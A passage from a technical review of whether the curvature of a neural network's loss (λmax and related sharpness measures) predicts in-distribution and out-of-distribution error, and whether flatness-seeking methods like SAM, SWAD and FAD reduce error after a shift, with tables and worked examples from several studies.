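For networks trained this way, the training settings largely determine λmax. If every network has the same step size, λmax barely varies and gives little basis for ranking them. If the step sizes differ, λmax ranks the networks by step size and predicts their errors only as well as the step size would. Cohen and colleagues state that they make no claim that λmax is connected to performance on new data.

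The rule has exceptions, including the late fall in λmax under cross-entropy. In wide or shallow networks, or on easy datasets, λmax may rise too little to reach the limit. Most researchers train on minibatches, and then λmax does not settle at a value that can be predicted from the training settings. According to Andreyev and Beneventano, the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, averaged over minibatches, settles near 2/η, while the full-data λmax stays lower.

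The learning rate η still limits λmax in minibatch training. Gilmer and colleagues, who trained with momentum, found that training succeeded only where λmax was at or below roughly 2/η. Many of their runs used warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero. As 2/η fell during warmup, λmax fell with it, and some networks that otherwise diverged trained successfully.

The learning rate influences sharpness even after correcting for the scale of the weights. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates were associated with lower adaptive sharpness, especially among networks trained with the same image augmentation. A high learning rate often helps a network trained from scratch but can damage a pretrained network's useful features during fine-tuning. The same link between learning rate and sharpness can therefore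 make sharpness correlate positively with OOD error in one set of networks and negatively in another.

### Changing λmax on purpose

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested whether training choices that lower λmax also improve ID accuracy. One choice was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the loss at the nearby weights where it is highest instead of at the current weights. Their main experiments used VGG-11 networks without batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 100 or 5,000 images. They tested dropout on a simpler network that classifies small pictures of clothing.

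| Change in training | Effect on λmax | Effect on ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Lower at every batch size | Better with small batches; the benefit sometimes vanished with large ones |
| Batch size and learning rate scaled together | Changed | No change |
| SAM | Lower at every batch size | Better with small batches; the benefit vanished with large ones |
| More dropout | Lower | Worse once dropout was excessive |
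| Batch normalization | Not consistently lower | Better |

Scaling the batch size and learning rate together changed λmax but not accuracy, and batch normalization improved accuracy without reliably lowering λmax. Gradient noise is a plausible explanation for the effect of scaling. The noise in minibatch training depends roughly on the learning rate divided by the batch size, and this ratio stays the same when both grow by the same factor. Noise would also explain why a higher learning rate helps less with large batches, which have little noise to begin with.

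A simpler explanation for the dropout result is that a network can have low curvature because it has learned too little. In the two-weight example, the network with u = v = 0 always outputs zero, yet its top eigenvalue is 1, lower than at any minimum.

Kaur and colleagues found an exception in an appendix experiment with batch normalization, where SAM did improve accuracy with large batches. They caution that their findings may not hold for other measures, such as the trace, and they measured only ID accuracy. Their experiments are the strongest evidence against the idea that low λmax causes good performance, but λmax could still predict error without causing it. Among networks trained with small batches at different learning rates, lower λmax did go with higher accuracy. But using λmax as a predictor requires knowing that the networks differ mainly in a setting like the learning rate.

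### When the right measure depends on the data

Even a measure that rescaling doesn't change can rank networks in the wrong order. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with diagonal linear networks, which predict Σuᵢvᵢxᵢ from the inputs xᵢ. The prediction is linear in the inputs, with coefficients bᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, but training adjusts the u's and v's separately.

If the inputs are standardized and uncorrelated, the Hessian at a minimum splits into one block per input, each like the two-weight example, with eigenvalues uᵢ² + vᵢ² and 0. λmax is the largest of these sums, so it can change when the u's are doubled and the v's are halved. The paper's analysis removes this dependence by scaling each perturbation of uᵢ by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and each perturbation of vᵢ by the inverse, although the paper prints these two factors swapped. The average-case measure, based on the trace of the rescaled Hessian,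 is then proportional to Σ|bᵢ|, and the worst-case measure, based on its top eigenvalue, is proportional to the largest |bᵢ|.

These two measures can disagree. Suppose the only training example has inputs (2, 1, 1, 1) and target 4. The coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) both fit it exactly. Their absolute values add up to 2 and 3.2, so the sparse rule is flatter by the average-case measure. The largest coefficients are 2 and 0.8, so the even rule is flatter by the worst-case measure. A small Σ|bᵢ| suggests better performance on new data if only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum |bᵢ| does so if most of them matter about equally.

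The formulas assume uncorrelated inputs, which is impossible in a sample with fewer examples than inputs, the same case in which many solutions fit the data exactly. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore tested the result by training 200 such networks on a task with 200 inputs, where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. Half the trace of the rescaled Hessian still approximated Σ|bᵢ| well, and it tracked the test loss better than the ordinary trace did. The rescaled trace and the rescaled top eigenvalue could rank the networks in opposite orders. Although the model was simple enough for theory to identify the right measure in advance, that measure's Kendall's τ with test loss was only about 0.8.

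### Attention and geodesic sharpness

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many image models, have symmetries that adaptive sharpness does not account for. Their attention layers compare parts of the input using two matrices, W_Q and W_K, but the result depends only on the product W_QW_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix A, and W_K by the transpose of A's inverse, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. If the two matrices have 64 columns, A has 4,096 free entries. Kühn and Rosenow described the same symmetry for purely linear networks, and it is exact in attention because there is no nonlinearity between the two matrices.

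Adaptive sharpness corrects for stretching individual columns but not for mixing them. For example, let q and k be vectors with two entries each and let the loss be ½(q·k − 1)². The weights q = k = (1, 0) and their rotation by 45 degrees, q = k = (0.71, 0.71), both give q·k = 1 and an ordinary λmax of 2. But the rotation lowers the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian from 2 to 1, so the correction creates the difference here.

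da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, propose geodesic sharpness, which treats all equivalent sets of weights as one point. The calculation works as follows:

1. Discard the part of a perturbation that only moves the weights along a symmetry.
2. Measure the length of the rest relative to the matrices themselves, so that equivalent weights give equal lengths.
3. Follow the shortest path through the resulting curved space (a geodesic) instead of a straight line.
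4. Find the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance.

The exact paths are not known for attention layers, so the method approximates them. The crudest approximation, a straight line, reproduces the existing adaptive measures.

da Silva and colleagues compared both measures with the ID generalization gap, meaning test error minus training error. (For the diagonal networks, which had almost no training loss, they used the test loss.) They tried two ways of measuring length in step 2, so the last column has two values.

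| Networks | τ for adaptive sharpness | τ for geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks on a sparse task | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP image models fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

Handling the symmetries strengthened every correlation, but the sign differed between groups of networks. Among the diagonal networks and the CLIP models, sharper networks had smaller gaps. This makes sense for the diagonal networks, because worst-case sharpness follows the largest coefficient and networks with a few large coefficients do better on a sparse task. No comparable explanation exists for the CLIP models. da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the changing sign limits the measure's use as a predictor. Someone with a new set of networks would have to measure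 the errors of some of them to learn whether sharper ones do better or worse.

Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi sharpness, which measures how unevenly curvature is spread within a layer. The formula divides each eigenvalue by the sum of the layer's eigenvalues, so rescaling the whole layer doesn't change the result. Rescaling a single hidden unit still can, because it affects only some of the layer's weights.

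Among ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, τ between the ID gap in loss and this measure ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 across layers, compared with −0.05 for the trace. These values are somewhat optimistic because the formula has a free parameter, and Zhang and colleagues report the setting with the highest correlation. Their rule for choosing the parameter from the shape of the spectrum agreed with the best setting in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A fairer test would use that rule to fix the parameter before looking at test losses.

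## Do networks with lower curvature make fewer errors after a shift?

Flatter networks do not consistently make fewer errors after a shift. In the largest comparisons, the correlation between sharpness and OOD error is weak, or it changes sign from one group of networks to another. Most of these studies used a measure of sharpness other than λmax, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether the top eigenvalue predicts OOD error.

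### Sharpness and in-distribution error

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) made the largest comparison, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers and tested each on a domain missing from its training data. The images came from three datasets in DomainBed, a benchmark for this kind of shift: RotatedMNIST (handwritten digits at six angles from 0 to 75 degrees), VLCS (photographs from four collections) and PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches).

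For each dataset and choice of training domains, they trained 100 networks with randomly chosen settings. The digit classifiers had 386,000 weights, and the others were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. The learning rate and batch size varied in all the networks, and weight decay and dropout also varied in the ResNet-50s. Networks with the same ID accuracy often differed considerably in OOD accuracy, so a second predictor could explain some of the remaining variation.

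Their measure of sharpness, described in the paper's appendix, comes from a 2019 study of generalization measures by Jiang and colleagues. It is a version that scales the perturbation of each weight to the weight's size, so it is closer to adaptive sharpness than to λmax.

The table gives Spearman's ρ between each measure and OOD error. Vedantam and colleagues calculated it separately for each environment (a choice of training and test domains) and averaged the results. In the last two columns, a regression predicts OOD error from a weighted sum of ID error and the measure. The weights are either the same for every environment or fitted separately to each one.

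| Measure | Alone | With ID error, same weights everywhere | With ID error, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID error | 0.712 | | |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |

Sharpness alone predicted OOD error poorly, and adding it to ID error made no practical difference to the prediction. The direction of the 0.117 figure is also unclear, because Vedantam and colleagues flipped the sign of any measure that correlated negatively with OOD error.

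The average may also hide stronger correlations that cancel. A ρ of 0.6 in half the environments and −0.4 in the other half would average 0.1. Two results hint at this. Vedantam and colleagues don't list sharpness among the measures whose sign they call reliable across the three datasets. Sharpness also explained 20.6% of the variance in OOD error, whereas a correlation of 0.117 would normally explain about 1%. Correlations of opposite sign could produce this discrepancy if the regression had separate weights in each environment, but so could a few extreme networks, because ρ depends only on ranks. If the signs do vary, sharpness would still be little use for a new domain, since nobody would know in advance which sign applied.

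The appendix also reports a regression that reached 0.804 by combining sharpness with ID error and four other measures. ID error and just one of those four measures reached 0.777, so the regression is not evidence that sharpness helps predict OOD error.

### Matching the sensitive directions

Fisher alignment did better than sharpness in the same experiment, and it uses the directions of high curvature instead of their steepness. It starts from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a network's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights:

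F = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ ∇pₖ(xₙ) ∇pₖ(xₙ)ᵀ / pₖ(xₙ).

Here pₖ(xₙ) is the probability of class k for input xₙ, N is the number of inputs, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is the same as the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it requires no labels. Vedantam and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Compute F on a sample of training inputs and again on unlabeled inputs from the new domain.
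2. Take the leading eigenvectors of each matrix, 75 for the photographs and artwork and 1,000 for the digits.
3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between every eigenvector from the training data and every eigenvector from the new data.
4. Pair the two sets one to one so that the cosines add up to as much as possible. The score is based on this best pairing.

They reasoned that a network is more likely to generalize if the same weight directions matter in both domains. This fits the quadratic argument, in which the rise in loss depends on both the eigenvalues and how the displacement lines up with the eigenvectors. Measures based on the eigenvalues alone did worse. The difference between the sums of the leading eigenvalues in the two domains had a ρ of 0.079, and another eigenvalue measure, apparently the ratio of the sums, had 0.298.

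The alignment score did better on digits (0.585) than on VLCS (0.368) or PACS (0.212). Its poor result in the regression with shared weights (0.092) may be partly due to its scale. If the score is a total, it can reach 1,000 for the digits but only 75 for the other datasets, so no single weight suits both. With separate weights, adding the score raised ρ only from 0.712 to 0.727.

The formula in the appendix also has a flaw that may have weakened the score. An eigenvector can point either way along its axis, but the formula uses the signed cosine. If the training eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new ones are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the best pairing scores 1.2. Reversing the last vector to (0.8, −0.6) leaves the curvature unchanged but raises the score to 1.6. Using the absolute value of each cosine would give 1.6 in both cases.

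Fisher alignment requires inputs from the new domain, so it can't replace λmax when only the training set is available. But it does suggest that measuring curvature alone misses something important about the shift.

### Sharper networks with fewer errors

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger networks, most of them transformers. They distinguished the strong hypothesis that sharpness correlates highly with error from the weak hypothesis that the flattest networks have low error, even if some sharp networks do too.

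Three of their groups consisted of networks that other researchers had trained:

- 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch, with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and two learning rates for a final stage of training. Their ID error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- A CLIP image model and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with random settings. CLIP learns from a much larger collection of images than ImageNet.
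- 50 copies of BERT, fine-tuned on a dataset called MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in the random seed.

The shifted image sets include ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. For BERT, the shifted data is HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple rules of thumb fail, such as the rule that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. That rule wrongly implies that "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "The lawyer was thanked by the judge."

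The table gives Kendall's τ between adaptive sharpness and error. A positive value means flatter networks tended to make fewer errors. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss for perturbations of limited size, and average-case sharpness is the average rise for random perturbations. The normalized columns use logit normalization to reduce the effect of confidence. All values are for the smallest perturbations that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried.

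| Networks | Test data | Worst-case | Worst-case, normalized | Average-case | Average-case, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers | ImageNet (ID) | −0.42 | 0.09 | −0.55 | 0.46 |
| | ImageNet-R | −0.27 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.38 |
| | ImageNet-A | −0.45 | −0.06 | −0.57 | 0.31 |
| 72 CLIP models | ImageNet (ID) | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| | ImageNet-R | −0.37 | −0.23 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
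| | ImageNet-A | −0.57 | −0.25 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| 50 BERT models | MNLI (ID) | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.34 | −0.35 |
| | HANS, word overlap | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

If the two rankings were unrelated, τ would fall between about −0.19 and 0.19 in 95% of cases for 50 independent networks, and between −0.16 and 0.16 for 72. Many of the correlations are therefore too strong to be due to chance. The range should be wider for the 56 vision transformers than for 56 independent networks, because they come from only 28 initial training runs, each continued at two learning rates.

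Among the vision transformers trained from scratch, the sign of the correlation depends on the normalization. This may be because networks trained with little augmentation fit their training images more confidently, which makes them flatter without normalization, but make more errors on new images. The strongest evidence that flatter networks make fewer errors comes from normalized average-case sharpness, with τ between 0.29 and 0.43 on the shifted datasets. But in another 54 networks of the same architecture, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, τ for the same measure was between −0.25 and −0.06.

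Changing the size of the perturbations can also reverse the sign of τ. For the CLIP models on ImageNet-R, τ for normalized average-case sharpness rose from −0.36 to 0.26 when the perturbations became four times larger. For the vision transformers trained from scratch, τ for the unnormalized version rose from −0.40 to 0.26 under a similar change. A researcher who chose the measure and the perturbation size after seeing the errors could therefore report either a positive or a negative correlation.

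The negative correlations for the CLIP models are harder to attribute to confidence, because most of them remain after normalization. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate is responsible. A small learning rate preserves pretrained features that work well on shifted images, but leaves the network in a sharper region. The models fine-tuned at higher learning rates were indeed flatter and had higher error on the shifted datasets. On ImageNet itself, which the fine-tuning data represent well, sharpness was nearly unrelated to error.

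They present this as a hypothesis. One way to test it is to compute a partial correlation, which estimates the relation between sharpness and error after removing what the learning rate accounts for:

(τ_SE − τ_SR τ_ER) / √[(1 − τ_SR²)(1 − τ_ER²)],

where S is sharpness, E is error and R is the learning rate. For example, suppose τ were −0.7 between sharpness and learning rate and 0.75 between error and learning rate. The observed τ of −0.57 between worst-case sharpness and ImageNet-A error would then shrink to about −0.1.

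If the hypothesis is correct, the negative correlation does not show that flat directions are harmful in themselves, and we learn little from the sharpness of a fine-tuned network whose learning rate we already know. For a downloaded network with no training records, we might still use sharpness as a proxy for the learning rate, but only if we knew that the network was fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch.

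### Pooling networks trained in different ways

Combining networks trained with different settings can hide or reverse a correlation that holds among networks trained alike. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness values of 10, 20 and 30 and OOD errors of 40%, 42% and 44%. Three others, trained with augmentation, have sharpness values of 40, 50 and 60 and errors of 25%, 27% and 29%. Within each group, sharper networks make more errors, so Kendall's τ is 1. When the groups are combined, the sharper network makes more errors in the six pairs within groups but fewer in the nine pairs between groups. The pooled τ is therefore (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

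The effect can be much larger with more groups. If two rankings agree on every pair within a group and disagree on every pair from different groups, the pooled τ is about 2/k − 1 for k large groups of equal size, or −0.5 for four groups.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in a more controlled experiment with 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Each network had a random learning rate from a hundredfold range and one of three strengths of SAM, including zero. Half the networks used extra augmentation and half used mixup, which trains on blends of two images, so there were four groups, one for each combination. The analysis included only networks with at most 1% training error, which left more ResNets than transformers.

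Among the ResNets, worst-case adaptive sharpness correlated strongly and positively with in-distribution error within each group. When the groups were pooled, τ was 0.30 with normalization and −0.36 without it. On the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, the pooled values were 0.18 and −0.42, and the relation was less clear because the groups overlapped. The negative values are compatible with a positive correlation within every group, because pooling four such groups can lower τ to about −0.5.

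The same problem appeared in the combined set of vision transformers, some trained on ImageNet alone and others pretrained on the larger dataset. The pretrained group had lower error but considerably higher worst-case sharpness, so choosing the flatter group would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

The within-group correlation is more useful for choosing among several runs of one recipe, while the pooled correlation is more useful for choosing between recipes or comparing networks from different developers. Vedantam and colleagues compared networks that differed in several random settings at once, so their result is closer to a pooled correlation. Their weak result could hide stronger correlations among networks trained alike.

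A correlation within a group can come from a setting that still varies there. Among the CIFAR-10 ResNets, the learning rate varied within every group, and higher rates went with lower sharpness. If higher rates also lowered the error, they could have produced the positive correlation between sharpness and error. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that learning rate, batch size and momentum all affect the amount of noise in training, as does weight decay in networks with normalization layers. Studies of sharpness often vary several of these settings, but the resulting correlations may all reflect the same effect of noise.

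Differences in settings do not explain every negative result. The CIFAR-10 vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and some differed tenfold in sharpness but had the same test error.

### Networks that differ only in random seed

The BERT models provide a cleaner test because they all used the same learning rate and other settings. They differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples, both set by the random seed. The models performed almost identically on MNLI, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%.

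Lower sharpness did not identify the better models, contrary to the flatness argument. On the three parts of HANS, worst-case sharpness had a weak correlation opposite to the predicted direction, with τ between −0.24 and −0.07. Some average-case correlations were stronger. With one perturbation size, τ was −0.58 on the word-overlap part, which is well beyond chance even for the strongest of 36 coefficients. Differences in training settings cannot have produced this correlation.

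The same measure, with the same perturbation size, had a τ of −0.39 on a second part of HANS and 0.16 on the third. The 50 models and their sharpness values were the same each time, and only the test sentences changed. A single number computed from the training data ranks the models in the same order for every shift, so it cannot correctly predict the order of their errors on two shifts if that order differs between them.

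Zou and colleagues found a correlation of the opposite sign in networks that also varied by seed. They trained on five of the six angles in RotatedMNIST, a dataset of rotated digits, and tested on the remaining one. In their main experiment, they trained four-layer fully connected networks using six seeds for each of four methods: ordinary training; SWAD, which averages weights from different points in training; mixup; and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the domains with the highest loss. In a plot that combines the four middle angles, flatter networks tended to have higher accuracy at the unseen angle.

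Their measure was κ, the squared weight norm times the trace of the Hessian, rather than λmax. The pseudocode in their appendix computes a one-layer version that multiplies each weight's squared value by its own part of the trace and adds the results, whereas their definition multiplies the two totals. If two weights have squared values of 1 and 9 and contribute 9 and 1 to the trace, the pseudocode gives 9 + 9 = 18, while the definition gives 10 × 10 = 100.

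Zou and colleagues also aligned the methods' scales before plotting them together, because different training methods produce features of different sizes, which affects κ. Rescaling can create a positive correlation in pooled data. In the earlier six-network example, dividing each sharpness value by its group's average changes the pooled τ from −0.2 to 0.4. The combined plot is therefore better evidence about differences between seeds than about differences between methods. Comparing two networks from different methods would also require several more networks from each method to find the right scale.

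The appendix contains a second experiment that avoids most of this pooling. It uses three-layer networks and 12 seeds for each of four methods, with SWA (an earlier form of weight averaging) and CORAL in place of SWAD and mixup. CORAL trains a network's features to have similar statistics in every training domain. Zou and colleagues plotted each method and angle separately and report that flatter networks had higher accuracy in every plot, but they give no correlation coefficients. With only 12 networks per plot, τ must be at least about 0.45 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the consistency across plots is stronger evidence than any single plot.

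Differences in training settings can't fully explain the disagreement, because both sets of experiments varied the seed and kept the training method fixed. Flatness still went with better performance on rotated digits and, by several measures, with worse performance on HANS. Other large differences remain. Zou and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and measured κ, while the BERT experiments used pretrained transformers and measured adaptive sharpness. The shifts also differ, since rotation changes every image in a similar way and HANS tests for particular shortcuts that a model may or may not have learned. Computing κ for the BERT models and adaptive sharpness for the digit networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

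### Evidence closer to λmax

One measure in the CIFAR-10 experiment, standard worst-case sharpness, is closely related to λmax. It does not rescale the perturbation by the size of the weights, so at a minimum of the loss it is about ½ρ²λmax for a small radius ρ. The table gives the range of τ over the four radii that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried for each architecture.

| Networks | τ with ID error | τ with error on corrupted images |
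|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18s | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| Vision transformers | −0.59 to −0.12 | −0.62 to −0.20 |

The most negative values for the transformers come from the smallest radius, where the measure should be closest to λmax. For each architecture, the measure correlates similarly with ID and OOD error, which suggests that it mostly reflects how well a network does on CIFAR-10 in general, rather than its response to corruption.

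This measure still differs from λmax in two ways. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed it on batches of 128 images, which can considerably overstate the full-data curvature. The gradient on a batch is also rarely zero, even when the full training gradient is. Within a radius ρ, a batch gradient of length g can raise the loss by up to ρg, while the curvature can raise it by up to ½ρ²λmax. The gradient's contribution is larger when ρ is below 2g/λmax, which is 0.02 for a gradient of length 1 and a λmax of 100. A very small radius can therefore make worst-case sharpness a worse substitute for λmax.

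The gradient matters even more for the ImageNet networks, because their training usually stops before the training error is near zero. The main sharpness measure limits the relative change in each weight separately. Its leading term is ρ Σ|gᵢθᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to weight θᵢ, and this term does not depend on curvature. In average-case sharpness, the gradient term cancels on average, because random perturbations are as likely to go up the slope as down it. The average-case correlations for the CLIP models were also negative at the smallest perturbation size, so the gradient is probably not the main cause of the negative correlations.

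Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, used λmax itself in a small test of which stage of training gives the best accuracy on new data. Gabdullin trained a ResNet-20 and a small vision transformer on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, after removing the images that the two datasets share. Accuracy was about 55% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99% on the training data.

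When training continued long after accuracy had leveled off, the eigenvalues shrank toward zero while accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed. The network's growing confidence in its predictions would explain the shrinking eigenvalues. In such a run, a falling λmax mainly indicates how long training has lasted.

Gabdullin compared two rules for choosing a training epoch (a full pass through the training data). One picks the epoch with the lowest λmax, and the other picks the one where the most negative eigenvalue is smallest in size relative to λmax.

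| Network | Choice by lowest λmax | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Choice by eigenvalue ratio | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Epoch 1,000 | 55.4% | Epoch 300 | 56.9% |
| Vision transformer | Epoch 900 | 56.4% | Epoch 450 | 56.8% |

The ratio did slightly better both times, but differences of 1.5 and 0.4 points in two networks are weak evidence for it. The result does show that λmax can vary greatly even when OOD error barely differs.

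Training settings made a much larger difference. With the same optimizer, random augmentation raised the vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54% to 75%. Comparing networks across such settings would be a more demanding test of λmax, but the networks would again differ in scale and confidence, which affect the eigenvalues. For this reason, *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (Gabdullin, 2024) calls the eigenvalues and the trace somewhat unreliable, especially for comparing different networks.

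## Does training for flatness reduce error after a shift?

On the most widely used benchmark datasets, methods that train for flatness usually lower average OOD error, by 0.3 to about 3 percentage points. It is less clear that flatness causes the improvement, because these methods also change the network in other ways.

A correlation between λmax and OOD error among existing networks may reflect a shared cause, such as the learning rate. Researchers can rule out many such causes by training networks with the same data, architecture and settings, and adding a flatness-seeking step to only some of them. If those networks consistently have lower OOD error, the added step is responsible. But the step could lower λmax and OOD error through separate mechanisms, in which case lowering λmax in another way might not reduce OOD error.

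### Sharpness-aware minimization

SAM replaces each ordinary training update with two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g on a minibatch and move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that point and use it to update the original weights θ.

The first step approximates the weights with the highest loss within a distance ρ of θ by treating the loss as linear over that distance. The second step treats the uphill move as constant, even though it depends on θ, which avoids computing second derivatives. Each update takes two gradients instead of one.

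The earlier two-weight network, with loss ½(uv − 1)², shows how SAM can lower λmax. At u = 2 and v = 0.6, the ordinary gradient is (0.12, 0.40). With ρ = 0.1, SAM instead uses the gradient at the uphill point (2.03, 0.70), which is (0.29, 0.84). Small ordinary steps keep u² − v² constant, but SAM's gradient has a larger u component relative to its v component, so u² − v² shrinks. The weights drift toward u = v = 1, the minimum with the lowest λmax. Since all the minima compute the same function, SAM lowers λmax here without changing the error on any input.

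*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compares SAM and seven variants with Adam, a standard optimizer. The table gives OOD accuracy under four shifts: digits rotated by 60 degrees, digits with higher pixel values, forest data from sites farther from water, and school portraits from later years.

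| Shift | Adam | SAM | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 25.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% |
| Brightened digits | 85.0% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| Forest cover | 69.8% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Portraits | 86.4% | 87.8% | 90.8% |

The reported average gains, relative to Adam's accuracy, are 4.76% for SAM and 8.01% for the strongest variants, or 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. The larger gain uses different variants for different datasets. The best single variant, FriendlySAM, gained 5.1 points. About two thirds of SAM's gain comes from the brightened digits. Adaptive SAM, which scales the uphill move to the size of each weight, did no better than SAM, although the same scaling matters a great deal when measuring sharpness.

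Some of the gain may not come from the uphill step. Schapiro and Zhao used a learning rate of 0.01 with SAM and 0.001 with Adam, and a higher learning rate can itself lower sharpness and change accuracy. They also report each SAM variant's best accuracy over at least five settings, but tried only one for Adam. Choosing the best of five equally good settings raises a score by about 1.2 standard errors on average, which could account for most or all of the 0.8-point gain on rotated digits.

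They also tested gradual domain adaptation, in which a network labels unlabeled data from a slightly shifted domain, trains on those labels, and repeats this until it reaches the target domain. Gradual adaptation raised Adam's accuracy on rotated digits from 25.3% to 93.8%. SAM added only 0.7 points on average across the four datasets, and the best variant for each dataset added 1.2. (The paper gives these as relative gains of 0.82% and 1.42%.) On three of the datasets, accuracy rose fairly steadily with ρ, which is good evidence that the uphill step had an effect. But K-SAM, a variant that uses only the examples with the highest loss, scored 8.7 points lower than Adam on rotated digits.

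The paper's theory does not explain these gains. For a single network, its main bound has the form

target error ≤ source error + S + C·W + a complexity term,

where S is the largest rise in error within a distance ρ of the weights, C is a constant, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. However, a lemma that the paper takes from earlier work already bounds the target error by the source error plus C·W. Since S is never negative, including it only loosens the bound. S also refers to the target distribution, so nobody could compute it from the training set. Schapiro and Zhao acknowledge a gap between theory and experiment, and note that their bound for gradual shifts has the same asymptotic rate as an earlier one without sharpness.

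### Averaging weights along the training path

Cha and colleagues' method, SWAD, instead trains a network normally and averages its weights over part of the run. It monitors the loss on held-out images from the training domains and starts averaging when that loss stops falling. The average includes the weights after every update, and averaging stops once the loss has stayed 20% or 30% (depending on the dataset) above its level when averaging began.

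Cha and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on five datasets, each time holding out one domain for testing. The datasets were PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles), TerraIncognita (wild animals photographed at four locations) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles). SWAD's average accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training. The 63.3% comes from an earlier study that used a third as many updates on DomainNet. When they reran ordinary training with the longer schedule, it reached 64.2%, so a fairer estimate of SWAD's gain is 2.7 points.

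The flatness measure was the average change in loss when the weights were moved a fixed distance in 100 random directions. For small distances at a minimum, this average reflects the Hessian's trace rather than λmax. On PACS, SWAD gave the flattest network in every comparison, on both the training domains and the unseen one. SAM's networks were also flatter on average than those from ordinary training.

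In a separate experiment on PACS, Cha and colleagues measured ID and OOD accuracy together:

| Training method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 97.6% | 83.8% |
| SAM | 97.4% | 85.5% |
| SWAD | 97.7% | 87.1% |

CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, improved ID accuracy about as much as SWAD but reduced OOD accuracy. Better ID accuracy therefore does not fully explain SWAD's OOD gain. SAM also improved ID accuracy, but its OOD gain of 0.2 points was not statistically significant.

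The timing of SWAD's averaging also matters. On PACS and VLCS, averaging the weights from every update over a fixed period late in training gave 81.7% accuracy, almost the same as averaging those from every hundredth update (81.6%). Choosing the period by held-out loss raised accuracy to 83.0%. Some of SWAD's advantage may therefore come from leaving out weights that have begun to overfit.

### Training directly for a low λmax

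*Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FAD, which penalizes two quantities. One is the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the weights, and the other is ρ times the largest gradient norm within that distance. At the minimum of a quadratic loss, these equal ½ρ²λmax and ρ²λmax, where λmax is the top Hessian eigenvalue, so both penalties push λmax down. FAD approximates the penalties with four gradients per update and no Hessian-vector products.

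They also measured λmax and the trace for ResNet-50s trained on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS. The accuracies below are averages over all four choices of test domain. SGD is plain minibatch gradient descent, AdamW is Adam with a different form of weight decay, and GAM penalizes only the gradient length.

| Optimizer | λmax | Trace | OOD accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 137.35 | 1,513 | 79.9% |
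| Adam | 131.25 | 1,382 | 84.2% |
| AdamW | 150.38 | 1,049 | 83.6% |
| SAM | 1.76 | 7.6 | 85.3% |
| GAM | 1.56 | 6.1 | 86.1% |
| FAD | 0.70 | 4.6 | 88.2% |

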